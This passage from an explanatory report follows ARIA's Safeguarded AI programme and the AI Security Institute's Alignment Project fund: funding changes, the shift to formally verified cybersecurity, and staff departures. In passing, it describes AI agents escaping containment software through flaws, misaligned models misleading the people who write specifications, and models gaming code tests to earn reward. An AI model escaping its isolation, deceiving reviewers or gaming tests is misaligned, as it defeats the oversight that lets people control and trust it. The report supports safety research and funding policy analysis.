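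There is less sign of overlap among the grant holders. Seven of the fund's 60 projects are at LawZero, Stanford, the Canadian institute Amii, and Yale and MIT, which share one. None of the seven projects' leaders also leads one of Safeguarded AI's 22 theory projects, and none of these institutions hosts one. Seven is a small sample, so there could be overlap among the other 53. MIT researchers hold grants from both ARIA and the fund, but ARIA's is a seed grant for designing biological circuits and the fund's is for work on the economics of incentives.

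Some projects are related even though different people run them. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a study, led by John Duchi, of the data that AI systems need to reflect honest human preferences. ARIA's social research addresses a similar question about safety specifications: how to find out which risks people will accept, and how to combine their answers when they disagree. The economists at Yale and MIT use mechanism design, the study of rules that give people good incentives, and ARIA names the same field as a basis for its work.

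None of this shows that ARIA and AISI planned their programmes together. Few researchers work on mathematical approaches to AI safety, so two British funders would probably share some advisers and grant holders even if they never spoke to each other. The collaboration agreement of July 2025 is better evidence of a formal relationship, although its terms are unknown. ARIA's original thesis mentions AISI, but the May 2026 version mentions neither AISI nor the fund.

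### Why ARIA changed Safeguarded AI

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of Safeguarded AI. The non-profit would have trained AI systems to write world models, search for proofs and carry out the rest of the gatekeeper process. Up to five teams had received funding to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. He did not say when ARIA made the decision, so it may have been before November.

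His reason was that AI had improved faster than he had expected. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his forecasts, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now expected commercial developers to produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no team worth funding. When he told colleagues this, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

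ARIA kept the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's £59 million, within the programme but moved it to the software tools for building models and checking proofs. It now wanted to make these tools more powerful and useful for a wider range of problems.

A second change came in early 2026, when ARIA cancelled plans to fund another round of practical applications, in fields such as energy and clinical trials, and chose cybersecurity instead. Existing projects could finish, including one led by the start-up HASH, which had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain to find good uses for the method.

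ARIA gave a more fundamental reason for this change. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, in which developers would offer it only through a gatekeeper and not as a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous systems off the open market, which ARIA considered false by 2026. In its new thesis, ARIA also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and chose to work on making society more resilient instead.

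### The new numbering

ARIA divides Safeguarded AI into "technical areas" (TAs), which it renumbered after the change. "TA2" therefore means different things in older and newer documents, and ARIA's funding page uses it in both senses.

| Original area | What happened | Present area |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Gained the £18 million and a wider scope | TA1, Tooling |
| TA2, Machine learning | ARIA cancelled it | None |
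| TA3, Applications | Refocused on cybersecurity first | TA2, Applications |

### Proving that software is secure

Safeguarded AI now aims to use large groups of AI agents to model and verify critical "cyber" systems (software and computer hardware) and "cyber-physical" systems, which also include physical equipment. A power grid and the programs that control it together form a cyber-physical system.

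AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, so ARIA wants them to produce a proof along with the code. It is also designing a shared database that could reject any change that lacks a valid proof. Many agents could then work on the same project at once without having to trust one another. People would concentrate on the specification and the assumptions.

Dalrymple's leading example in November 2025 was a firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. Power stations and water systems once communicated over their own wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. Earlier work suggests that proofs can help. HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, used formally verified software in real machines, including a helicopter that could carry a crew, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.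 The main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs for large programs, which ARIA hopes AI can reduce. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

ARIA invited proposals in May 2026. "Blue Teams" work in eight-week cycles to build software or hardware with proofs of its main security properties, and a separate "Red Team" attacks the results. The attacks matter even when every proof is correct. For example, a firewall proven to block all messages from unapproved addresses can still let in an attacker who forges an approved address, if the specification did not cover forgery.

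ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes this as a £20 million call, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each of three to six Blue Teams. ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used in millions of Android devices. The projects average £2.75 million, about six times the average Alignment Project award, and together will cost almost as much as that fund's whole first round. Blue Teams can still apply, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter.

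### Is Safeguarded AI now closer to the fund's questions?

ARIA has moved closer to the first of the two challenges that AISI set the fund, which is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and further from the second, which is to design systems that do not attempt them.

The project on containing AI agents bears directly on the first challenge. An agent normally runs inside software that limits which files and networks it can reach. If that software has a flaw, the agent might find it and escape. A proof that the software has no flaws of a certain kind would hold whatever the agent was trying to do. Software verified in this way could also support AISI's own work, because the safety argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched relies on isolating a research system, and verification could make that isolation more reliable. Better isolation would not protect staff who followed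 bad advice from the system.

More secure infrastructure would help in a different way, by limiting the harm that an escaped AI system or a criminal using AI could do. But this is general cybersecurity, and most of it would be worth doing even if every AI system were perfectly aligned.

On the second challenge, ARIA has dropped the part of its programme that would have trained AI systems and now expects to use other developers' models. Its 2026 thesis leaves open whether these will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The proof checker lets ARIA use a model without trusting its proofs, but a misaligned model could still mislead the people who use it to write and review specifications. ARIA's programme therefore has more to gain from the fund's research than before.

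ARIA could still influence how companies train their models. It plans to release its tools freely, and ARIA's interview with Dalrymple suggests that AI companies could use them to set new training tasks. Developers often reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, which encourages it to find tricks that satisfy the tests without solving the problem. A proof must cover every case, so cheating is much harder. Proofs partly address the fund's problem of rewarding true answers, but only for claims that someone can state formally. Training models with proofs would also make them better programmers without necessarily changing their goals.

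### The fund's second round

The AI Security Institute replaced its promise of a summer round with a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It gave no reason, and directed researchers to its other academic grants.

The older schemes described in AISI's *Grants* are not close substitutes for the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and misuse, while the Alignment Project offers up to £1 million. Another scheme supports 20 projects on risks to wider systems such as financial markets and healthcare, and is closed to new applicants.

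The notice does not affect the first-round projects, and those lasting two years could continue into 2028. But without a second round, ARIA has had no new applications to assess or projects to choose from. This removes the most obvious way for it to take a larger part in the fund.

The two bodies may also no longer share a ministry. ARIA's website now lists its sponsor as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and if the government has put AISI under a different department, any future cooperation will have to involve both.

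### Geoffrey Irving's departure

AISI has also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who made the public case for the fund at its launch and helped develop prover-estimator debate. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job to date. None of his stated reasons concerns the second round, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

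UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (August 2026) reported that the institute had made other leadership changes, appointing Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete, a government adviser on AI, had helped set up the institute. Neither took over Irving's post.

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which he co-founded to work on the alignment of AI systems more capable than people, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant worth roughly £120 million, more than four times the total of the fund he left. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has promised $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

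Resolution will pass on a small part of its funding to outside alignment researchers, some of whom might otherwise have applied to AISI. ARIA is not funding this for now, because Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.
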